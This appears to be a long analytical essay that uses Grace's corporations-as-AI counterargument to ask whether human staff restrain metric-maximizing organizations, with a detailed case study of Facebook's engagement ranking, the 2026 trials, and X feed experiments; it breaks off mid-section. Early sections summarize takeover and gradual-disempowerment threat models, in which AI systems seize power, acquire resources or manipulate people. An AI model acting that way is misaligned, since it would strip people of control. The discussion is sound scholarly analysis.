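# Organizations That Let Algorithms Maximize a Metric: Feeds, Ad Auctions, Fast Trading and Human Restraint

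## The argument about human restraint and the terms it needs

Large organizations judge their success partly by metrics, which are numbers such as a retailer's sales, a television network's audience figures, or the minutes people spend in a social media company's app. Most organizations could push their metrics higher than they do. A newspaper could run a more lurid headline, or a landlord could charge an elderly tenant the most the market will bear, and quite often somebody decides against it. Restraint here means holding back from actions that would raise the metric. In recent decades, some organizations have handed some of their decisions to software that picks whichever action scores best. The software may decide which post a user sees next, how much to bid for an advertisement, or when to buy or sell a share. What happened to restraint in those organizations is relevant to a dispute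 about artificial intelligence (AI).

The dispute is over the standard argument that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Katja Grace (2022) summarized that argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* in order to list the holes in it ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future). Her summary has three steps. First, AI systems more capable than any person will probably be goal-directed, because goal-directed systems are useful and people will pay for them. Second, their goals will probably be bad, because nobody knows how to write human values down, and it is easy to find goals that work for a time and then do great damage. Her example is a system told to maximize company revenue, which might serve the company well until it had enough influence to harm society openly. Third, such systems would be able to take control of the future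 from humans, either fast or by slowly accumulating power.

Grace then applies the same argument to corporations. Corporations are goal-directed, since goal-directed behavior is profitable. Nobody knows how to give a corporation a goal that matches human values, and revenue is the kind of goal that works for a while. Corporations can also do things far beyond the ability of any individual, so by this argument we should expect them to destroy humanity or gradually take over its future. A couple of details don't carry over (corporations are not produced by machine learning), but she doubts that they are essential. Few people believe the conclusion. Corporations cause real trouble, but other people and organizations mostly keep it within bounds, so the argument "proves too much about corporations".

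Grace anticipates the reply that corporations may spare the world because they are "made of humans so can be somewhat reined in", or because they are not smart enough or not coherent enough. Any of these may be right, but then anyone arguing that AI is an existential risk has to name the property that keeps corporations safe and show that AI lacks it. Grace is asking for a missing premise and does not claim to have refuted the argument. She ends by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

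Her essay also gives a reason why restraint might survive in machines. A system that single-mindedly maximizes one quantity is hard to use safely, so buyers should prefer one that pursues their aims well enough without ruinous side effects, much as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules. But she adds that some of the side effects fall on other people, so buyers will probably choose more single-mindedness than is good for society. This qualification matters a good deal for advertising and social media.

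### Replies to Grace

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, supply the missing premise, which is about power. A corporation has no clear way to become stronger than humanity, because it contains relatively few people, who only partly share its aims and have great difficulty coordinating. AI systems could grow past that limit. Jenner and Treutlein also think that economic incentives could lead to a very bad outcome in the long run, but far more slowly than AI capabilities grow, if at all. On this view, corporations are safe mainly because they are weak, and the decency of their employees explains rather little.

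*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to using corporations as the example, because governments are the most powerful human organizations and have a worse record. They have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times, and some have seized great power and brought disaster on large populations. The reply leaves open whether this record supports the AI-risk argument, since no government has ever ruled everyone and none seems to last forever. But governments, like corporations, consist of humans, so human membership alone cannot guarantee much restraint. The reply also observes that governments would never let a company keep nuclear weapons. Some of the good behavior of corporations may therefore be due to the stronger organizations that constrain them.

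Neither reply tests the idea that people inside an organization restrain it. A partial test is possible where an organization kept its owners and its line of business but moved one type of decision from staff to software. The software in these cases is far less capable than the AI in Grace's argument, so they offer little evidence about what a superhuman system would do, but they offer some about what the staff had been contributing.

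### Institutions that depend on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that the people do contribute something. The title refers to a loss of human influence that can happen without a sudden takeover or a scheming machine. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, and they offer two reasons. First, people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Second, the systems cannot run without human labor and thought, which gives people an influence that nobody had to design. For example, officials apply the law with discretion, and soldiers and police officers can question or refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this implicit influence matters more than the explicit kind, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen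 a society without it.

If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. The paper also claims that where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people did. This is the claim closest to Grace's argument. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because a firm that insists on strict human oversight will lose ground to one that gives it up. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends this into a loop in which an institution removes human judgment because it sees it as an expensive bottleneck, people lose the skill they no longer practice, and they can no longer contest the machine's decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that there may first be a halfway stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants whose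 work could drift from human values and still win on efficiency. If so, the presence of a person on a team does not show that the person's judgment had any effect.

This argument is a forecast, and its historical support is mostly analogy. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income and so have less need of their citizens. They also concede that institutions full of people have committed murder and genocide. In their account, a system's dependence on people limits how badly it can treat them and for how long, but doesn't ensure day-to-day decency. They note that algorithms already make some of the choices in product recommendation, trading and logistics. Nobody has yet seen institutions run without people, but these fields, though a small part of the economy, show at least part of what that would look like.

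### Metrics, proxies and Goodhart's law

An organization usually cannot measure what it cares about, so it uses a proxy, a metric that stands in for something harder to measure. A school that cares about learning counts test scores, and a search engine that cares about usefulness may count clicks. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue that goal-seeking systems can hardly avoid proxies because they cannot observe most goals directly, cannot foresee every consequence, and must rank their options on a single scale to choose consistently.

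An optimizer is a procedure that searches possible actions for those that score highest on a metric. A sales manager who tries two scripts and keeps the better one is carrying out a weak version of this procedure, while software that compares thousands of options for every customer is carrying out a much stronger one.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example that can be worked by hand, based on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's formal model of incomplete proxies. Only happiness (x) and beauty (y) have value, and the true value of a situation is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and because resources are limited, 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the optimizer's metric is happiness alone. Suppose it begins with two units of each and takes the following path.

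| Happiness x (the proxy) | Beauty y | Resources in use, 2ˣ + 2ʸ | True value x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

While there are spare resources, each gain in the proxy raises true value by the same amount. From the third row on, happiness can increase only if beauty decreases, and the last quarter of a unit of happiness reduces beauty by two units. An overseer who saw only the left-hand column would see improvement all the way down. The best available mix, about 3.32 of each, has a true value of 6.64, but the optimizer doesn't search for it because it maximizes only happiness.

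Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that go under the name:

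- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is probably not the best.
- **Extremal.** The proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range and behaves differently outside it. Neth's example fits here, because the relation changes when the resources run out.
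- **Causal.** Somebody raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. A teacher who alters the grades has raised the grades and taught nothing.
- **Adversarial.** Other people with goals of their own respond to the metric. John and colleagues describe how French officials in Hanoi in 1902 paid a cent for each rat's tail, after which tailless rats appeared in the streets and some residents began to breed rats.

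According to Manheim and Garrabrant, the importance of these mechanisms depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy. A flawed metric can therefore work for years when the people using it are busy with other things, then fail soon after a strong optimizer starts maximizing it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how likely very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. If they are likely enough, a search for the highest scores mostly turns up cases where the measure is badly wrong. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimization of a general-purpose AI starts to do harm, since that would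 require a mathematical statement of the true goal. John and colleagues, however, find that the failure is often only partial, and that some proxies stay informative under heavy pressure. Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to look for damage wherever an organization began to pursue a proxy harder, but evidence is needed to establish whether there was any and how much.

### Where restraint comes from

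"Made of humans" runs together several ways in which an organization may come to hold back.

One form of restraint is case-by-case judgment, where a person decides each action: an editor places a story, a trader makes a trade, a rental agent sets a rent. The person sees the particular case and can decline to take a profitable action. The soldier who refuses an order in Kulveit and colleagues' account uses this kind of judgment, which is the first form of restraint lost when software makes the decisions.

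Design judgment is the work of choosing the metric, setting its weights and limits, and deciding whether to launch a change. Designers may add a guardrail, which is a second number or fixed limit that a change must not breach however much it raises the main metric. Automation leaves this work to people and may even enlarge it, since one choice of weights now governs millions of actions. But designers mostly see averages, so when a harm occurs that would have made a clerk at the counter stop, they may see only a small movement in a chart, or may not see it at all.

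Outside rules are the limits that law, courts, regulators and exchanges impose. They can restrain an organization even if its staff have no scruples, provided somebody can enforce them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes that condition central for advanced AI. It argues that institutions that protect people by penalizing conflict will last only while the penalties they can impose stay large relative to what the AI can produce, and that if the laws bind regardless, what matters is whether the enforcer shares human aims. A company that runs a feed or a trading program is in a more ordinary position, since it has assets to fine and managers to take to court.

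An organization that automates its individual decisions is thus still made of humans in one sense but not in another. If it loses its restraint when it automates, that restraint probably came from people judging each case. If it stays restrained, human judgment in the system's design or outside rules may be enough to restrain it, and the analogy between corporations and AI is somewhat stronger.

### Automation, competition and the room to act

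If an organization pursued its metric much harder after it brought in software, one explanation is automation: the software searched more widely than people could, and it had none of the scruples, boredom or distraction that had slowed them down. The rival explanation is competition: other organizations would have taken customers or profits from any that held back, so this one would have pushed just as hard with human staff.

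Competition does not always work in that direction. John and colleagues list it, alongside monitoring by managers and the company's sense of mission, among the forces that keep a company's internal metrics in line with its goals, because a firm that chases a foolish metric loses money and may fail. In that case competition protects profit, which is itself only a proxy for value to customers. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, simulates competitive pressure at that higher level. In his model, competition alone would force everyone into practices aimed wholly at the proxy, but people's own motives hold it back. A simulation can't establish what happens in a real industry, but this one suggests that both explanations may be needed. Competition would push firms toward the proxy, people's motives would limit that push, and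 automation would remove the limit.

Cases where only one of the two changed would help separate the effects of automation and competition. If a monopolist or public agency with no likely rival automated and then pursued its metric more aggressively, that would suggest that automation was the cause. Competition would be the more likely cause in an industry where rivals with human staff already pushed their metrics to the limit. Timing can also help if the change in behavior closely follows the new software or the arrival of a new competitor, but it helps less where competition was the reason for buying the software, the pattern Kulveit and colleagues predict. Experiments that put people back into individual decisions would give more direct evidence, as long as they record whether those people ever overruled the machine.

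Software's greater skill can also be mistaken for a loss of human restraint. Software may raise a metric through actions that no employee had thought of, in which case scruples had never prevented them. Stronger evidence of lost restraint would be records showing that staff knew an action would raise the metric and declined to take it, and that the software later took it. Internal documents can also show whether managers saw the harm and launched a change anyway. If they did, design judgment was present but failed to restrain them, and the reasons they gave at the time may show whether they feared a rival.

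A separate claim is that a machine optimizer might do limited damage simply because its action space, the set of actions it is able and permitted to take, is narrow. A program that orders posts cannot lobby a legislature, however much that might raise its score. Grace imagines AI systems that maximize Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law, so that people buy far too much but nobody dies. Jenner and Treutlein doubt that the harm would stay this mild as the tasks get harder. A system that reliably achieves what all of humanity currently cannot must find new ways to reach its objective, and they expect most of these to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.

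The best evidence on whether narrow permissions prevent harm would come from an optimizer whose owners let it take more kinds of action while keeping its metric the same. If the new actions caused new harms, the earlier limits had been preventing them. The number of people affected and the speed of the system need separate attention, because a program with only one permitted action can still do great damage by repeating it a billion times before anyone checks.

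## Facebook and Instagram: a feed ranked by predicted reactions

The basic function of the software behind a social media feed is to rank posts. Facebook's software does this for close to three billion people, and in 2021 the ranked list, called the News Feed, took up most of the time they spent on the site. The company, which renamed itself Meta that year and also owns Instagram, sells their attention to advertisers, so it has a reason to want more of it.

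Outsiders know an unusual amount about how the company decided what its feeds should maximize. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, shared a large set of internal documents with US regulators, and journalists reported on them. Three trials in 2026 revealed more.

### How the feed picks a post

When someone opens the app, the software collects candidates, many of them recent posts from the friends, groups and pages that the person follows. A statistical model trained on past behavior then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this person is to like it, comment on it, pass it on, and so on. Each action carries a weight, a number that people at the company choose to express how much they want that action to happen. The software multiplies every probability by its weight and adds up the results:

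score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here w₁ is the weight of the first action and p₁ is the predicted chance that this person will take it. The post with the highest score goes to the top. Whatever the person does next becomes training data, which is one reason the predictions improve. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court relied on similar testimony in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on such algorithms, explained that developers set the goals and the software ranks posts to meet them.

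While the software searches for posts with high scores, the company runs a slower search for software that produces high engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. Engineers keep proposing new weights and models and testing them on live users. A random group gets the new version, everyone else keeps the old one, and the company compares the two groups' engagement. Versions that do well can launch. Narayanan testified that very short experiments were the common practice at Meta. Such a test will detect a fall in comments within days, but it will probably miss a user who slowly comes to dislike the app, or a teenager who sleeps badly for a year.

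The weights strongly affect what people see, and one set of them is public. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz based on the leaked documents, describes a point system that Facebook adopted in 2018. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. The points measured how well the feed was doing, and Facebook organized the feed to produce as many of them as it could. To show their effect, the example below simplifies this by using the points directly as ranking weights. Suppose the software has to choose between a friend's photo of a new dog and an article about race that half of its readers will find insulting. The probabilities below are invented.

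| Action | Points | Chance, dog photo | Expected points | Chance, article | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 1.20 |
| Score | | | 0.70 | | 1.50 |

The photo is four times as likely to get a like, and it is expected to get more responses overall (0.25 against 0.14). The article still scores much higher, nearly all because of comments. A comment of thanks and an insult both earn 30 points. Facebook also applied multipliers that depended on whether an interaction was between friends, group members or strangers. In this example, the photo's points would have to count a little more than double for it to outrank the article.

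A system that ranks posts by predicted reactions can favor quarrels without being explicitly programmed to, because people tend to comment on quarrels and someone has set the value of a comment at 30.

### The 2018 change and its two motives

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that he was changing the goal of the company's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. The company called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Zuckerberg cited research which found that passively consuming media, including video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He presented the change as a sacrifice and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook.

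The internal documents also show a second motive, which was staff's fear that users might eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and for years people had been writing fewer posts about their own lives. Staff studied the decline and came to suspect that professional video was part of the problem, but one data scientist wrote in 2020 that they never really worked out why it had happened. One employee gave both motives in a training video, saying that the company had an ethical duty not to turn its users into zombies and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

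There is nothing sinister about having two motives, and by the company's own measures the change worked. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The fall in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant ones. The episode is some evidence that Facebook's managers could give up part of a metric, since they accepted a fall in time spent. But in return they got another kind of engagement, which they regarded as a better sign of the health of the business.

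Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many felt their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was what spread. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while the company's posts about animals and self-care failed to spread. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

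Political parties gave similar accounts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the algorithm change. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but used what worked. The researchers heard much the same from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to suit the platform.

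This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. The feed had rewarded comments, and people who depended on it for their living learned to manufacture them. The complaints have weaknesses as evidence. BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of 2018 (the right-wing site Breitbart's had dropped 46%), so publishers had reason to resent the change whatever it did to public debate, and a political party that has become more hostile may find it convenient to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also report that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months, but that period began in the autumn of 2017, before the change and during a crisis over Catalan independence. The complaints are more credible because Facebook's own researchers took them seriously. A team of data scientists wrote that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and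 news, and other researchers found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts.

### What staff proposed and what executives accepted

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who neither follows nor is friends with the original author. His colleagues later focused on a part of the ranking formula called downstream MSI, which raised a post's score if the software predicted that people further down the reshare chain would comment on it or share it again. A post could therefore rise in one person's feed because of how strangers would probably react to it later, although the stated purpose was to bring friends and family together.

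Early tests showed that weakening downstream MSI for civic and health information helped reduce false content. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020 and was also making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the civic and health change to other subjects. By her account of the meeting, he was open to testing this but did not want to apply it broadly, and the company would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

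The condition in that last phrase reverses the usual role of a guardrail, since it protected the main metric from the staff's attempt to reduce falsehood and anger. Stepanov's wording suggests that a small loss of MSI might have been acceptable, but a fix that worked by removing the comments and reshares that made up MSI was likely to reduce it too much.

Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, responded publicly that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that the company has an integrity team to track down such cases. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is surely right, but the data scientists had made a narrower claim about what the feed rewarded. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding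 tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

Facebook gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post investigation of the same documents. The company reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so indicated a stronger feeling. One employee asked early on whether this would fill the feed with controversial posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

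Facebook's existing remedy was to demote bad posts, often by halving their scores, but this doesn't always help. Halving the article's score in the table gives 0.75, which is still higher than the photo's 0.70. Some real posts scored as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed. When the company finally set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users were as active as before.

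In this instance, restraint did the company no measurable harm, yet it took about three years to arrive. Fear of losing users to a rival could explain some of that delay, because managers did not know how much harm restraint would do until they ran the test. But neither that fear nor the software, which would have ranked posts with any weight it was given, explains why they were slow to run it. The delay seems to have been an ordinary organizational one, in which concerned staff had to persuade managers who had a target to meet.

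In 2019 Instagram began hiding the number of likes on posts for some users, hoping to reduce the anxiety that comes from comparing oneself with others. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the test, named Project Daisy, did not improve teenagers' overall well-being, but that executives still recommended a launch, partly because parents and the press would like it. In May 2021 Instagram and Facebook let users hide the counts but left them visible by default. Project Daisy suggests that a feature can look harmful without being harmful by itself, and that a company may keep such a feature for reasons other than protecting engagement.

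### Minutes as a target

The 2026 trials added evidence about an older metric, time spent, and about who had chosen it. Zuckerberg had set a goal of increasing time spent by 12% for 2016. Internal "milestones" had daily use rising 15%, from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had made passing TikTok a goal. People rather than algorithms proposed these figures, and at least two of those responsible were among Meta's most senior executives.

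Zuckerberg answered that time is a proxy for value, because people spend more time with a service they find useful, and that the company had since dropped its time goals. The 2018 change, which he had expected to reduce time spent, is consistent with dropping those goals. A milestone for 2026 is harder to reconcile with that claim, unless it was only a forecast. Time is a reasonable but limited proxy for value, because a count of minutes doesn't distinguish time spent on something useful from time spent on a video that starts playing by itself at one in the morning.

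According to an internal Meta presentation from August 2022, cited by New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use, and 7.4% used it late at night, when most people would be asleep. According to a May 2020 presentation, the teenage brain is about 80% mature, and because the unfinished part is responsible for judgment and foresight, teenagers are very vulnerable to novelty and reward. It also included a diagram in which fewer notifications led to fewer sessions and then to less time spent. A June 2023 presentation described the ranking of teenagers' feeds as "especially driven by engagement terms".

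Narayanan told the court that Meta could have used the same data and learning methods to serve other goals. He said it could ask users more often what they valued, rely less on impulsive behavior as a signal, give more weight to safety, or measure value over the long run. He thus treated the metric as a choice Meta could have made differently while keeping automated ranking. He did not show that a feed built this way would keep its users. Independent experiments on feeds bear on that question, and on whether engagement ranking changes what people see and feel.

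### The verdicts, the order and the settlement

New Mexico's case was the first to reach a verdict. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading young users about the risks of its apps. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, that came to $375 million.

A day later, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The sums are tiny for such companies, but the verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media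 addiction* (2026).

In New Mexico, Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second phase without a jury, to decide whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and what to do about it. On August 6 he ruled that they were. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treating young people, and to change its apps for users under 18 in the state. Meta has said it will appeal. The order's five-year term pauses during any appeal if Meta posts a bond.

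The third trial, in a federal court in Oakland, California, ended in its second week. On August 26 Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, without admitting wrongdoing. The judge approved the deal the same day. The settlement gives Meta six months to make the product changes and ten years to complete the payments, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The changes are therefore due around the end of February 2027.

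| For users under 18 | New Mexico order | Multistate settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit across Facebook and Instagram | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Night | No push notifications from 10 pm to 7 am, with some exceptions | No access from midnight to 6 am, unless a parent agrees |
| School hours | No push notifications, with some exceptions | Notifications off by default |
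| Like counts | Off, unless a parent agrees | Off by default |
| Ranking of posts | No change | Option of a feed that is not personalized |

*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) quotes the phrase "hard cap" for the settlement's daily limit, which parents can switch off but teenagers cannot. Time spent on messages and long videos does not count toward it, according to China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026). New Mexico's limit is looser, at an average of three hours a day, but the order makes no provision for parents to lift it. The settlement also requires pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes, according to KTVU's *Facebook and Instagram’s new limits on kids under settlement*. Of these terms, only the option of a feed without personalization, reported in OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to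 $17 billion settlement* (2026), directly affects how posts are ranked, and users have to choose it.

Both sets of limits would mainly affect the heaviest users. Meta's 2026 milestone was 46 minutes a day, well below a two-hour cap. The cap would reach people like the top 1% of Facebook's teenage users in New Mexico, who spent at least 290 minutes a day on that app alone. If the harm falls mostly on them, a cap is a sensible remedy, though the company could still try as hard as before to increase the time people spend below the cap.

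The judge declined to order changes to the algorithm, although he found that recommendations, autoplay and endless scrolling combine to encourage addictive or problematic use among adolescents. He found the state's proposals for the algorithm vague and aspirational, and thought they would interfere with Meta's business about as much as putting a polluting factory into receivership. In his view, changing how the feed displays posts would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online companies from liability for what their users post. His court also had authority over only one company. Because competitors use the same features, restricting Meta alone could damage it badly and, as he said of strict age checks, might send users elsewhere. He left such rules to legislatures and regulators.

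The settlement is meant to address that last problem through money. EPIC, a US privacy organization, notes that roughly 30% of the sum is payable only if TikTok and YouTube adopt matching restrictions and make matching payments. If they do, the limits on Meta's teenage users also become stricter. Meta (2026) urged both companies to join, arguing that the protections would be truly effective only if they did. Meta has an interest in binding its rivals, but the judge in New Mexico had reasoned similarly.

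### Objections from both directions

*Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports some critics' complaint that the states won concessions by agreement that would not have survived constitutional review if a law or a court had imposed them. In the Los Angeles trial, lawyers for Meta and YouTube repeatedly asked whether the evidence was about other people's posts, for which Section 230 protects the companies. The plaintiff's lawyers replied that they were suing over design. The New Mexico order shows how hard it is to separate design from content. Judge Biedscheid ruled that Section 230 did not block the state's claim, because it concerned design, but then declined to change the most important parts of the design because doing so would affect content.

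The cause of the harm is also uncertain. The judge accepted an expert's estimate that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. The expert based this estimate on a review of published studies and on survey data, adjusted for the other factors the survey had recorded. It covers social media as a whole, and more American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok daily than use Instagram or Facebook. The evidence also included a list of other proposed explanations for the national decline in teenagers' mental health, among them gun violence, poverty and isolation. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) quotes Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, as saying that it is unclear which features do the most damage. She expects the evidence for any single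 feature to be weak because the features matter in combination. If she is right, Project Daisy's disappointing result is unsurprising, and some of the remedies in the table above may have disappointing results too.

Other critics think Meta was treated too leniently. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was disappointed that the New Mexico order left autoplay, endless scrolling and recommendations alone. Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* reports that Florida stayed out of the settlement and that its attorney general called the money "peanuts". The $17 billion settlement equals about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue, but it is far more than any jury had made the company pay over the design of its feeds, and it includes an outside auditor.

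European regulators have more direct powers over design. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine a large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for failing to deal with the risks its systems create. In May 2024 it opened proceedings against Meta, partly over whether the interfaces and algorithms of Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behavior in children. In February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding against TikTok over endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender, and suggested that TikTok would have to adapt the recommender. Companies can contest a preliminary finding before any final ruling. But the Commission can apply one standard to every large platform, which the judge in New Mexico said he could not do.

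### Which decisions the machine made

The software selected which post each person saw next and predicted from users' behavior which posts would draw comments. No one at Facebook picked out the BuzzFeed list or the Polish party's attacks for promotion. People made most of the other decisions. Those at Facebook chose which actions to count, set a comment at 30 points, and set the milestones for minutes. They also counted reactions down the chain of reshares, then stopped for health and civic information and declined to go further. Publishers and politicians decided to write angrier posts.

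Facebook is therefore a weak example of an algorithm running beyond its owners' control. Staff saw a problem, described it accurately and proposed limits, and executives accepted some and refused others after considering the effect on the metric. People still made design decisions after ranking was automated, and they often favored the metric. Facebook also has no earlier period for comparison, because it never had editors who placed each post by hand and might have objected to some of them.

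The lack of case-by-case judgment is easier to see where the software recommends people. In June 2019 an internal Meta study found that teenagers made up 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for sexual purposes. In October 2020 an employee wrote that the feature People You May Know was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules. An employee who had to make those introductions one at a time would probably have stopped. The software made them because it predicted that they would lead to engagement, and the staff found out by counting afterward. Meta tightened its protections for teenagers considerably while the New Mexico case was under way, and the court has now ordered it never to recommend a minor's account to an adult who has no connection to the child. This simple guardrail requires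 Meta to know who is under 18, which is difficult, but Meta can adopt it without replacing the ranking algorithm or giving up engagement as a metric.

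## Experiments on engagement-ranked feeds at X and elsewhere

Meta's internal documents show what its staff thought their ranking did to people, but many of the trends the staff described have several possible causes. An experiment can separate those causes by giving similar people different feeds and comparing the results. Outside researchers have run several such experiments on X, the social network called Twitter until July 2023.

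X is well suited to experiments on ranking because users can choose between two feeds. An algorithm ranks "For you", while "Following" shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. The company also published its source code in 2023. In April of that year, the ranking algorithm predicted ten types of engagement with each post, including reposts, replies and staying on the post for at least two minutes.

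### What the ranking at X selects

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared X's engagement-ranked feed with a chronological feed in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the top ten posts from each person's ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts that person followed. The users then answered questions about all the posts in random order.

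Milli and colleagues report differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of variation. Researchers usually call 0.2 SD a small difference and 0.5 SD a medium one. Ranked posts were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side than posts in the time-ordered feed, both by 0.24 SD. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD. If anger followed a bell curve, the average ranked post would be angrier than about 68% of time-ordered posts. Among political posts alone, the anger gap was 0.75 SD. Readers felt somewhat worse about the other side after reading the ranked posts (0.17 SD).

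For each post, participants in the audit also said whether they wanted to see posts like it. Overall, they preferred the ranked posts, but only by 0.06 SD. Among political posts, they preferred those in the time-ordered feed, by 0.18 SD. Yet in Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. For political posts, at least, engagement appears to be a poor proxy for what people say they want.

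Milli and colleagues simulated ranking by stated preference, re-sorting each person's twenty or so posts by whether that person said they wanted to see them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Stated preference is therefore an imperfect proxy too, at least if the goal is to make politics less hostile. However, the simulation had few posts to choose from, and engagement ranking had already selected about half of them. A larger pool might have included civil posts from the other side that readers would welcome.

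The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and the audit captured only one moment. The comparison may also understate the ranking's effect, because the ranking had already shaped the time-ordered feed by influencing, over the years, which accounts people followed and probably what those accounts posted.

### Do ranked feeds change political attitudes?

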